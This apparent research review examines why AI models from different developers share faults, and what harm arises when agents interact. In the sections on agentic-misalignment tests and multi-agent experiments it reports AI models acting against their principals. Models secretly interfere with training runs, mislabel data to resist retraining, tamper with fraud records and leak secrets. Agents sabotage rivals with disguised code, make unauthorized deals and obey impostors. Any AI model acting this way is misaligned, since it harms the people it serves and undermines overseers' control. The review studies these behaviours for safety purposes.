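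Not every study finds such similarity. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of just 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models it tested. The weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. This reverses the usual finding that better models are more alike, but the study used only 62 tasks, so the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could easily be as high as 0.35. Results also vary on whether models from the same family are more alike. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made similar errors when estimating unknown quantities, with a correlation of 0.59, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

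Mixing families may not prevent many joint failures, even when it reduces the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one reading method, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly.

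The formula at the start of this section shows how this can happen. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and has a backup from the same family that also fails 10% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, they fail together on 4.2% of tasks. Replacing the backup with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but if the new backup fails 20% of the time, the two will fail together on 5.1% of tasks. A model from another family is therefore a good backup only if it is also reliable.

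Among equally capable models, choosing ones that differ can still help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models from 20 providers. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, not because the models are similar. To account for this, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often any two would choose the same wrong answer to each question. They also measured how differently two models wrote by testing how much space a file-compression program could save by compressing their answers together. Models that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer mistakes. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the benefit was modest partly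 because the available models were so similar.

### From quiz errors to alignment failures

A model usually fails a quiz question because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. A misaligned model may know what its principal wants but do something else. Two models could have the same gaps in their knowledge but different goals, or the reverse, so a correlation of 0.56 between quiz errors is not an estimate of how often two models would turn against people together.

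Tests of safety judgement are a little closer to the question. Hossain and colleagues gave the same three leading models 300 cases from a safety dataset, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. But the models matched the dataset's labels only 71% of the time, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the labellers. A model can also recognise a safe answer and still behave unsafely.

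*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked at behaviour instead. The researchers sent 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from three families and used another model to judge whether each reply went along with a harmful request. At least one model failed on 509 prompts, and all seven failed on 18. If the models had failed independently at their individual rates, at least one would have failed on about 1,370 prompts, and almost certainly there would have been no prompt on which all seven failed. The failures were therefore strongly correlated, which made it less likely that any model failed on a given prompt and much more likely that they all did. Some of this correlation again comes from differences in difficulty between prompts, since nearly half were harmless and gave the models little opportunity to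 fail.

The results also suggest that using a variety of models protects against this kind of failure. On 491 of the 509 prompts, at least one model gave a safe reply. On 43 prompts, all three of Google's Gemma models failed and none of the other four did. This variety helps if every model has to approve a request before anyone acts on it, but all 509 prompts are dangerous if a malicious user can try each model in turn. The models were fairly small and old, so today's leading models may be more or less alike.

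For stronger models, the evidence is mostly about averages. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios and found that models from every family were vulnerable to inputs designed to make them misbehave. But two models that each fail in 5% of scenarios may fail in the same ones or in completely different ones. The study also found that models that behave well in one respect tend to behave well in others, which suggests that some models are safer overall but doesn't show whether the weaker ones fail in the same scenarios.

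Real incidents have not filled this gap. Tieman and Markou note that hundreds of agents took part in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face and that few refused. But those agents came from OpenAI, so the attack is evidence about how one developer's agents fail together and provides little evidence about whether a competitor's would have joined in.

The most dangerous failures may also be too rare to appear in ordinary tests, or may occur only when a model has a real opportunity to gain power. For less extreme failures, developers could learn a lot by running the same scenarios on each other's models and publishing the result for each scenario. Goel and colleagues ask for similarly detailed results from ordinary benchmarks, which often report only an overall score. Two models that each misbehave in one scenario out of 1,000 would almost never misbehave together in 10,000 shared scenarios if their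 failures were independent, but would do so about five times if their failures had a correlation of 0.5.

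## Why separately built models share faults

The largest developers pretrain their own models, yet these models make many of the same mistakes. Some likely causes, such as training on the same web text, are hard for any developer to avoid. Others, such as using the same supplier, are easier to change.

### The same web text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, much of it from the web. A falsehood that is common on the web is likely to reach every model trained on a large part of the web, even if the developers never exchange anything.

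*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares how models from four families describe the world's writing systems, and finds that they depart from the evidence in the same directions. It attributes this to web text, arguing that the models have almost nothing else in common. But the developers may also have used similar human feedback, or trained on each other's outputs. Spiro, whose three models made similar forecasting errors, lists web text, human feedback and architecture as possible causes but does not separate their effects. Across five topics, the models' errors resembled those that human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. This hints at web text as the cause, since the models may have learned people's biases from their writing. But with only five topics, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in twenty.

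Experiments give firmer evidence. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained an open-weight base model (one that has only had pretraining) to follow instructions, using about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed it how to write metaphors, but none used the topics or images being tested. The model still used one image most often for four of the five topics, a habit it must have learned in pretraining. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Five to seven copies of an example were enough to change the habit. Later training can therefore remove a habit from pretraining if the developer targets it, but a fault that nobody has noticed will probably survive.

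Favourite metaphors are harmless, and it is uncertain how far different developers' models share them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models from different developers often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes in the same words. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) replies that any two answers to the same question look somewhat alike. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so this baseline similarity explains only part of the result.

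A cleaner test would be to train two models in the same way on texts that don't overlap. If they still had the same faults, shared text could not be the main cause. But results from small models might not apply to large ones, and repeating the experiment at full scale would be very expensive.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Every developer's training data also contains stories, research papers and news reports about AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. A model that learns to predict such text may learn that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same when it is told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

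In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson thinks that the 2026 attack on Hugging Face will almost certainly appear in future training data. He argues that if such incidents keep happening, each generation of models could become more inclined to form unauthorised groups, although he does not expect a large effect from this incident. To test this, developers could train otherwise identical models with and without text about such incidents, then give both the same opportunities to misbehave. Better behaviour on well-known tests would not be sufficient evidence, because a model may recognise a test it has read about.

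### Learning from a rival's model

One model's answers can become another model's training data. This happens by accident when a developer collects web pages that people wrote with a chatbot. Developers also do this deliberately through distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. They routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

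A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs picks up the teacher's errors along with its skills. Suppose two models would each get 10% of questions wrong, independently, but one copies the other's answers on a random half of the questions. Both will then be wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. Students of the same teacher will also share faults with each other.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed another 151 million exchanges, between May and July, to Alibaba. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory about distillation. According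 to the advisory, the companies used outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, and some of the details look wrong. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model came out until later in 2025. But if the accusations are broadly true, the leading open-weight models have fewer independent origins than they have developers.

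Developers are trying to stop others from distilling their models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But a 90% cut in the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic had attributed to all three developers in February. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This would make the student model less like its teacher, but it might do so by giving the student new faults.

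Good behaviour may not pass to the student as easily as skill does. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. One likely reason is that distillers collect useful answers and have little interest in refusals. A student could then inherit its teacher's blind spots but not its safeguards.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the teacher's answers doesn't always stop a trait from passing to the student. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment as follows:

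1. Researchers give a teacher model standing instructions to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue short sequences of numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They train a student on the remaining sequences without showing it the instructions.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

The teacher and student started from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Cloud's group used different base models, such as GPT-4.1 for the teacher and a Qwen model for the student, the preference did not pass to the student.

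*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student with the same base model can imitate those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction, and acquires the love of owls as a side effect. In a model with a different base, the shift that best reproduces the numbers may have nothing to do with owls. In tests of ten traits, these directions helped predict text from the model they came from more reliably than text from other models.

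Results from 2026 showed that more kinds of traits can pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher cheat at chess by altering its internal activity, then trained students only on number sequences the teacher produced. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did the same on 23.5% of such prompts and never did so on prompts with a man's name. The teacher and student shared a base model in all these experiments.

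Feng and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference even when training adjusts all its weights, given enough data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues instead that the effect depends on a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a model only in restricted ways. When Feng and colleagues used 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time after the most restricted training, but only 3% of the time when they adjusted all its weights. With 500,000 sequences, adjusting all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. Developers who train on large amounts of data therefore can't rely on their choice of training method to protect them.

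Transfer does not always require a shared base model. Feng and colleagues observed weak transfer between different base models. They also describe a related effect, phantom transfer, in which the teacher favours something, such as the United Kingdom, while answering ordinary questions. Researchers remove every answer that seems to mention or favour the country, yet students trained on the remaining answers acquire the preference, even if they have a different base model. Later work suggests that faint traces of meaning remain in the text and that people and models can often spot them. Answers in ordinary language may therefore carry hidden preferences between developers' models better than numbers do.

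For now, the limit gives developers that pretrain their own models fairly good protection from each other's hidden traits. Companies that adapt the same open-weight model are much more exposed. Suppose one company's Qwen-based agent has learned to cheat, and the company publishes a large set of the agent's harmless-looking answers. Ten other companies could train their own Qwen-based models on those answers, and the models could pick up the same tendency. A filter would find nothing to remove. The companies might still detect the tendency after training, because *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies such traits from the changes in a student model's weights, without using the training data.

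### Similar training, tests and suppliers

Developers also use similar methods after pretraining. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) found that models from several developers wrote overwhelmingly positive book reviews, even of books that had divided human readers. Wu and colleagues suspected that this came from the training that teaches models to give answers people prefer, but Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training mostly reveals and amplifies habits from pretraining. Each explanation could be right for different habits, since people may well prefer a cheerful review but have no reason to prefer a particular metaphor for time.

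Graders could also spread faults. Developers increasingly use one model to score another's answers in training. Kim and colleagues found that a grader tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake itself. If several developers train against the same grader, all their models are rewarded for making its mistakes.

Similar training may have contributed to two incidents in 2026. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another during the attack on Hugging Face partly because it had trained them to take orders from other agents. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training. If it doesn't, such training is a weaker explanation for both incidents.

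Benchmarks can make models alike even if their faults are initially unrelated. Suppose there are 1,000 possible faults, and two models each start with a random 100, so they share about ten. A benchmark that detects half of the 1,000 lets a developer remove about 50. If both developers use this benchmark, their models will share about five faults. If one of them instead uses a benchmark that covers the other half, the models will share none, although each will still have about 50. There is little direct evidence about how much this matters in practice. Developers seem to tune their models to public tests, but nobody has shown that models tuned to different tests have less similar faults.

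Some shared causes lie outside the models. Agents from rival developers may run on the same cloud, install the same software and visit the same websites. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment, such as a hidden trigger on a popular site, could make many agents misbehave at once. Inputs designed to make one model misbehave often work on others, though *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that even models trained alike are not all vulnerable to the same inputs. Developers that hire the same company to test their models, or use the same auditing software, may miss the same faults.

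### Six developers' models in the same scenarios

Most of this evidence concerns preferences and wrong answers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, is one of the broadest comparisons of actual misbehaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in the same fictional situations, with 20 runs per model.

In the first scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The agent's manager has overruled it and restricted its right to post messages, and the training run is about to start. In the second, the founder of a failing company has paid himself $35,000 and wants the agent to tidy the records before investors see them. In the third, the agent believes its company is about to publish a misleading safety claim, and the researchers count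 how often it sends confidential information to outsiders. The table shows the number of runs, out of 20, in which one model from each developer misbehaved.

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 | DeepSeek V4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfered with the training run | 5 | 7 | 19 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Did so secretly | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tampered with records | 1 | 13 | 6 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
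| Leaked information | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Interfering with the training run was the only behaviour that appeared in every model tested for it. All 12 did it at least twice, and they usually told the team. Almost all the secret interference came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which in one run replaced a file with zeros to make the experiment seem to have worked. Eleven of 13 models tampered with records at least once, and seven of 13 leaked information.

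The models also failed in different scenarios. Across the 12 models that took both tests, the correlation between interfering with the training run and tampering with records was about −0.14, so a model's behavior in one scenario barely predicted its behavior in the other. Models from the same developer differed too, with Claude Opus 4.6 interfering in 13 runs and Opus 4.7 in two.

Distillation doesn't seem to have made Kimi behave like Claude. The US agencies list several Claude models among Moonshot's sources. But Kimi K2.6 tampered with records in 17 runs, while none of the five Claude models did so in more than eight. This fits Anthropic's warning that safeguards do not carry over, although nobody outside Moonshot knows how much Claude data went into K2.6.

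### How much the scenarios explain

The scenarios could account for much of the overlap. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations in which models misbehaved, and they refined the training-run scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A story in which a manager silences a reasonable objection strongly encourages interference, and some human employees might interfere too. The same auditing agent ran every scenario and GPT-5.5 judged every run, so a mistake by either could make different models look alike. Some models may also have suspected they were being tested, a possibility Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs. The sample is also small. Opus 4.8 interfered in five of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 11% to 47%.

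A fourth experiment varied the prompt's wording. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that the opposite label would have that effect, it was wrong 3.3% of the time.

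Changing one sentence clearly made a large difference, but not equally for every developer's models. The five Claude models gave the wrong label 62% to 86% of the time, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. The fault looks specific to Claude models, but the researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to be sensitive to, such as mass surveillance and distress in AI systems. Other developers' models might be sensitive to different subjects. To find out, researchers would need to search equally hard for scenarios that cause the fault in each developer's models, then test all the models on the full set.

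### What makes models differ

Developers also train on data their rivals don't have, such as licensed archives and their own users' conversations, and design their models for different products. These differences make their models' answers somewhat less alike. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.857 for two answers from the same model.

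Anthropic's Constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company's models should behave, and they often agree, although such documents could also push models further apart. Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, according to Lynch and colleagues. In the fraud scenario, both documents would have the agent refuse to help, without altering the records or going behind the founder's back. GPT-5.5 violated this by covering up the fraud in some runs and secretly warning the victims in others. If both companies succeeded in training their models to follow these documents, the models would become safer and more alike in such cases.

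Different aims do not necessarily mean fewer faults either. Claude's mislabelling appears to come from defending its values too zealously, which Anthropic's own Constitution forbids. A rival with other aims may avoid that fault but have a different one.

### The price of deliberate diversity

Governments or large customers could ask developers to use different data and methods from one another, but the drawbacks might outweigh the benefits. Models can be alike because they all produce good answers. Wu and colleagues found that models wrote programs with a narrower range of algorithms than people did, partly because the models favoured correct, efficient solutions. More variety would have meant more bad programs, though an overlooked weakness in a popular solution could end up in many companies' software.

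Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview if the firms ranked people at random, but about 20% got none when each firm used a randomly chosen language model. Some of these people were presumably unsuitable, and random ranking would be a bad way to hire.

For alignment methods, the answer depends on how many systems must fail before the harm occurs. Suppose the best method fails 2% of the time, and when it fails, it fails for every developer using it. Four other methods each fail 10% of the time, and all five fail independently.

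| Outcome with five developers | All use the best method | Each uses a different method |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 2% | 35.7% |
| Three or more fail | 2% | 0.5% |
| All five fail | 2% | 0.0002% |

Diversity makes a disaster about 18 times as likely if one misaligned system is enough to cause it, but far less likely if one aligned system is enough to prevent it. But if all five methods share a 2% chance of failing from a common cause, such as something in web text, diversity only adds more individual failures.

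Diversity in pretraining data may be the most useful kind and also the hardest to get. If Fortier and colleagues are right that many shared habits come from pretraining, a developer would need different pretraining data to avoid them, and leaving out much of the web would probably make its model worse. No developer has much reason to accept a worse model so that models overall are more varied.

Developers could take less drastic measures, such as using different graders and testing companies while all keeping the best alignment method. They could also share their tests. In the earlier example of two benchmarks, each developer could remove all of its model's faults by using both. And if developers adopted a new training method a few months apart, a hidden flaw might show up in one company's models before the others had started using the method.

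## Harm from interaction when each agent serves its own principal

Even if two models had no faults in common, their agents could do harm when they interacted. A travel firm's agent and a hotel's agent might both follow their instructions but fail to agree on a price, leaving the firm without rooms and the hotel without guests. A developer that tests its model alone will miss such harms, because they depend on what the other agent does.

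### Miscoordination, conflict and drift

Agents that each serve their own principal can cause harm through miscoordination, conflict or drift. Miscoordination occurs when principals share an aim but their agents' actions clash. Conflict occurs when principals have opposed aims and their agents fight over them. Drift occurs when each agent serves its principal but the agents together move society away from what people want.

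| Harm | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Two rescue services' agents send every ambulance to the same crash | Better communication or a shared convention |
| Conflict | Two firms' agents delete each other's changes to a shared program | A bargain, or someone with authority over both |
| Drift | Every firm's agent drops human checks to save time, until nobody understands the market | An agreement that covers nearly everyone |

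In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) also counts collusion among the risks of interacting agents, but collusion involves too much cooperation rather than too little. Real cases can combine competing and shared interests. For example, drivers in a traffic jam compete for space on the road, but all want traffic to move.

### Agents on the same project

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents in each group all ran the same Claude model and shared a forum and a code repository. In the groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but added few of them to the game. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview added most of their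 changes to the game, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 produced agents that both shared files and finished most of their changes. Putting one agent in charge of the rest made little difference.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In another of the experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, which should have led the group to the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups running other models were right in 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance.

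Interaction can also be useful. When 45 agents searched for software flaws together, they found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The group used about four times as much computing, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, they used about the same amount of computing per flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so a company that used both would find more than with either alone.

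It is hard to predict whether agents from several developers would coordinate better or worse than copies of one model. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Shared habits like this cause problems when agents need to choose different things. If two agents can each take one of two repair jobs, and each picks job A 90% of the time, they will take the same job 82% of the time. If one comes from another developer and picks job B 90% of the time, they will take the same job only 18% of the time. But if the agents have to meet on one of two radio channels, they will succeed 82% of the time with the same habits and only 18% with opposite ones. Mixing developers helps with some tasks and hurts with others, unless the agents can talk first.

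### The flooded job queue

Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate and the system picks among the requests at random, so each agent gets 10% of the places. An agent that doubles its rate gets 2/11 of the places, or about 18%, so each agent has a good reason to speed up. If all ten double their rates, each is back to 10%, and all of their principals are worse off because the system spends more of its time turning requests away.

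The 2.4 million requests come from a single run, so they show how bad the problem can get, not how often it occurs. But the same incentive exists outside computer systems. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on the time and money it takes to submit an application, a comment or a legal filing to limit how many they receive. If everyone's agent files every claim its principal is entitled to make, the office that processes them may stop working even if every claim is honest.

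Harm from agents sending too many requests could be harder to fix when there are several developers. A single developer that supplied every agent could limit how often they all sent requests. If a developer with competitors limits its own agents, its customers will lose their places to people whose agents have no limit, and some will switch to another developer.

### Three agents and one program

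The worst behaviour in these experiments came from conflict between agents. Anthropic based one test on a situation it had observed in real use. Three agents had the same job of converting a program from Python, but each had a different target language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

With every model, the agents soon treated each other's work as deliberate interference and began to sabotage it. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.8 agent disguised its script for stopping competing programs as a routine system monitor.

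| Model | How the conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unresolved |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by a truce after a lockout |
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs, in some of them after a lockout |

An ending by force meant one agent had locked the others out. In a truce, all three agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. Many of these agents removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to decide.

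Planting disguised code in a colleague's work breaks the limits that protect others, so these were not aligned agents that happened to produce a bad result. The experiment is better evidence that meeting a rival can bring out misbehaviour that an agent working alone would have no occasion to show.

A truce between agents can also harm their principals. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and the losers handed over the program. Two of the three principals would then have lost their conversion through a deal they had never approved. An agent that stops and asks its principal avoids both the fight and the unauthorised deal, but takes longer.

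All three agents in every run were copies of one Claude model, so the results may overstate or understate the conflict between agents from rival developers. Copies may be unusually likely to accept each other's proposals, in which case Mythos 5 would reach a truce with a GPT or Gemini agent less often than 98% of the time. Copies may also escalate because they share a bad habit, in which case adding one calmer model would stop the escalation. A mixed group might also contain one agent that is much better at locking the others out. Researchers could test this by running the experiment with one agent from each of three developers and comparing the results with those for three copies of each model.

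### How two faithful agents can both lose

Agents can fail their principals by bargaining too hard, even without sabotage. Suppose a block of hotel rooms is worth $100,000 to the travel firm and costs the hotel $60,000 to provide, so a deal creates a gain of $40,000. Each agent must demand either $10,000 of the gain (a modest demand) or $30,000 (a firm one) before seeing the other's demand, and neither can back down. If the demands total more than $40,000, there is no deal. Otherwise, the two sides split anything left over equally.

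| Gain to the firm, gain to the hotel | Hotel's agent is modest | Hotel's agent is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's agent is modest | $20,000, $20,000 | $10,000, $30,000 |
| Firm's agent is firm | $30,000, $10,000 | $0, $0 |

If the hotel's agent makes the firm demand with probability q, a modest demand is worth an average of 20 − 10q thousand dollars to the travel firm, and a firm demand is worth 30(1 − q) thousand. The firm demand is better when q is below one half. If each agent thinks the other is 40% likely to be firm, each expects $18,000 from a firm demand and $16,000 from a modest one. Both therefore make the firm demand because it is the best choice for their principals given what they believe, and both principals get nothing.

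In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each agent is firm half the time, so a quarter of the deals fail. Each principal gains $15,000 on average, instead of the $20,000 it would gain if both agents were modest. Making either agent more loyal wouldn't recover the difference, because disloyalty didn't cause the loss.

The result depends on the agents being unable to back down. If they could try again after a failure, they would probably find a price that both preferred to no deal. But an agent has a reason to give up the option of trying again, since the other side has to give way to a demand it knows is final. Software could make such commitments easier to prove, for example if a principal published an agent's instructions and then locked them. The only loss here is hotel bookings, but the same structure would be very dangerous between agents acting for armies.

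One developer could train all its agents to split gains equally. Rival developers would have to agree on such a convention, and each might refuse because customers like agents that win. Copies of one model don't need such a convention if they know that they will make the same choice. They can then only get $20,000 each or nothing, so they should both be modest. But real copies don't always cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy, betrayed one another at the same time and lowered their own rewards.

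### Agents that obey the wrong person

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) found that its agents, unlike those discussed so far, often did not know whom they served. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to manipulate six agents that had email accounts, stored files and control of their own virtual machines. Four of the agents ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, while two ran Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. The study covers two developers' models, but each of its detailed cases of agents influencing one another involves only one model.

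The agents did most of what strangers asked, unless a request looked obviously harmful. One gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner. Another researcher took the display name of an agent's owner and opened a new private chat. The agent accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. In a negotiation, the other side is a stranger with a strong motive to try similar tricks. The travel firm's agent might try hard to get a low price and still tell the hotel the most the firm will pay.

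Bad instructions can also spread between agents. A researcher persuaded an agent, Ash, to help write a "constitution" and keep a link to it in memory, then added special days with their own rules to the document. On one of these days, Ash tried to trick other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too. Shapira and colleagues add that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's.

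Contact between agents sometimes made them safer. A researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When they later discussed the request, the first warned the second that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the second said it would stop complying. In another case, the two agents agreed that an email from someone claiming to be their owner was a fraud. They were right, but they had checked by asking the account that the email said an impostor controlled. These are selected cases, and the researchers did not try to estimate how often agents fail.

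### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) mixed stronger and weaker models, all from one developer. In December 2025, agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend. The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5. One of these was the real market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the other two runs, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

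Stronger models got better terms for the people they represented. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Among 161 items that sold in at least two of the runs, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

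The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 difference is more than twice Opus's $2.45 advantage as a buyer, so part of it probably reflects differences in what the agents sold.

Participants hardly noticed any of this. On a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in three.

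A higher price is a loss for the buyer and a gain for the seller, so unequal agents don't necessarily make society poorer. Haiku also wasn't disloyal to anyone. But people who can't tell that their agent is losing have no reason to replace it or complain. The leading developers' best models are close in ability, so the larger gap may be between people who pay for the best agents and people who use cheap ones.

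### Whether aligned agents make an aligned group

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that used the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks asked for business proposals and drew on real enforcement actions by US agencies. One of these asked how a regional bank could increase its profits, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. Of the other two tasks, one asked for a program to recommend news articles and the other for a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In both, the business goal conflicted with ethics, because false articles attracted more views and treatment cost money.

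Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents refused to write a proposal more often, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores on the business proposals. People who rated a sample of proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

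Shen and colleagues found two main reasons in the records. When a manager divided up the work, agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, did not consider ethics, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. Agents that did object had little influence. Their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent devised a method that would recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself but approved the first one.

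A newer model narrowed the gap in two of the three kinds of task. The table shows how much a team's score differed from a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

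The researchers did not find a similar gap for two OpenAI models, but neither is a good test. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. All the agents in a team also had the same goal, so the study provides evidence about what happens to alignment when agents divide up work, but little evidence about agents with rival principals.

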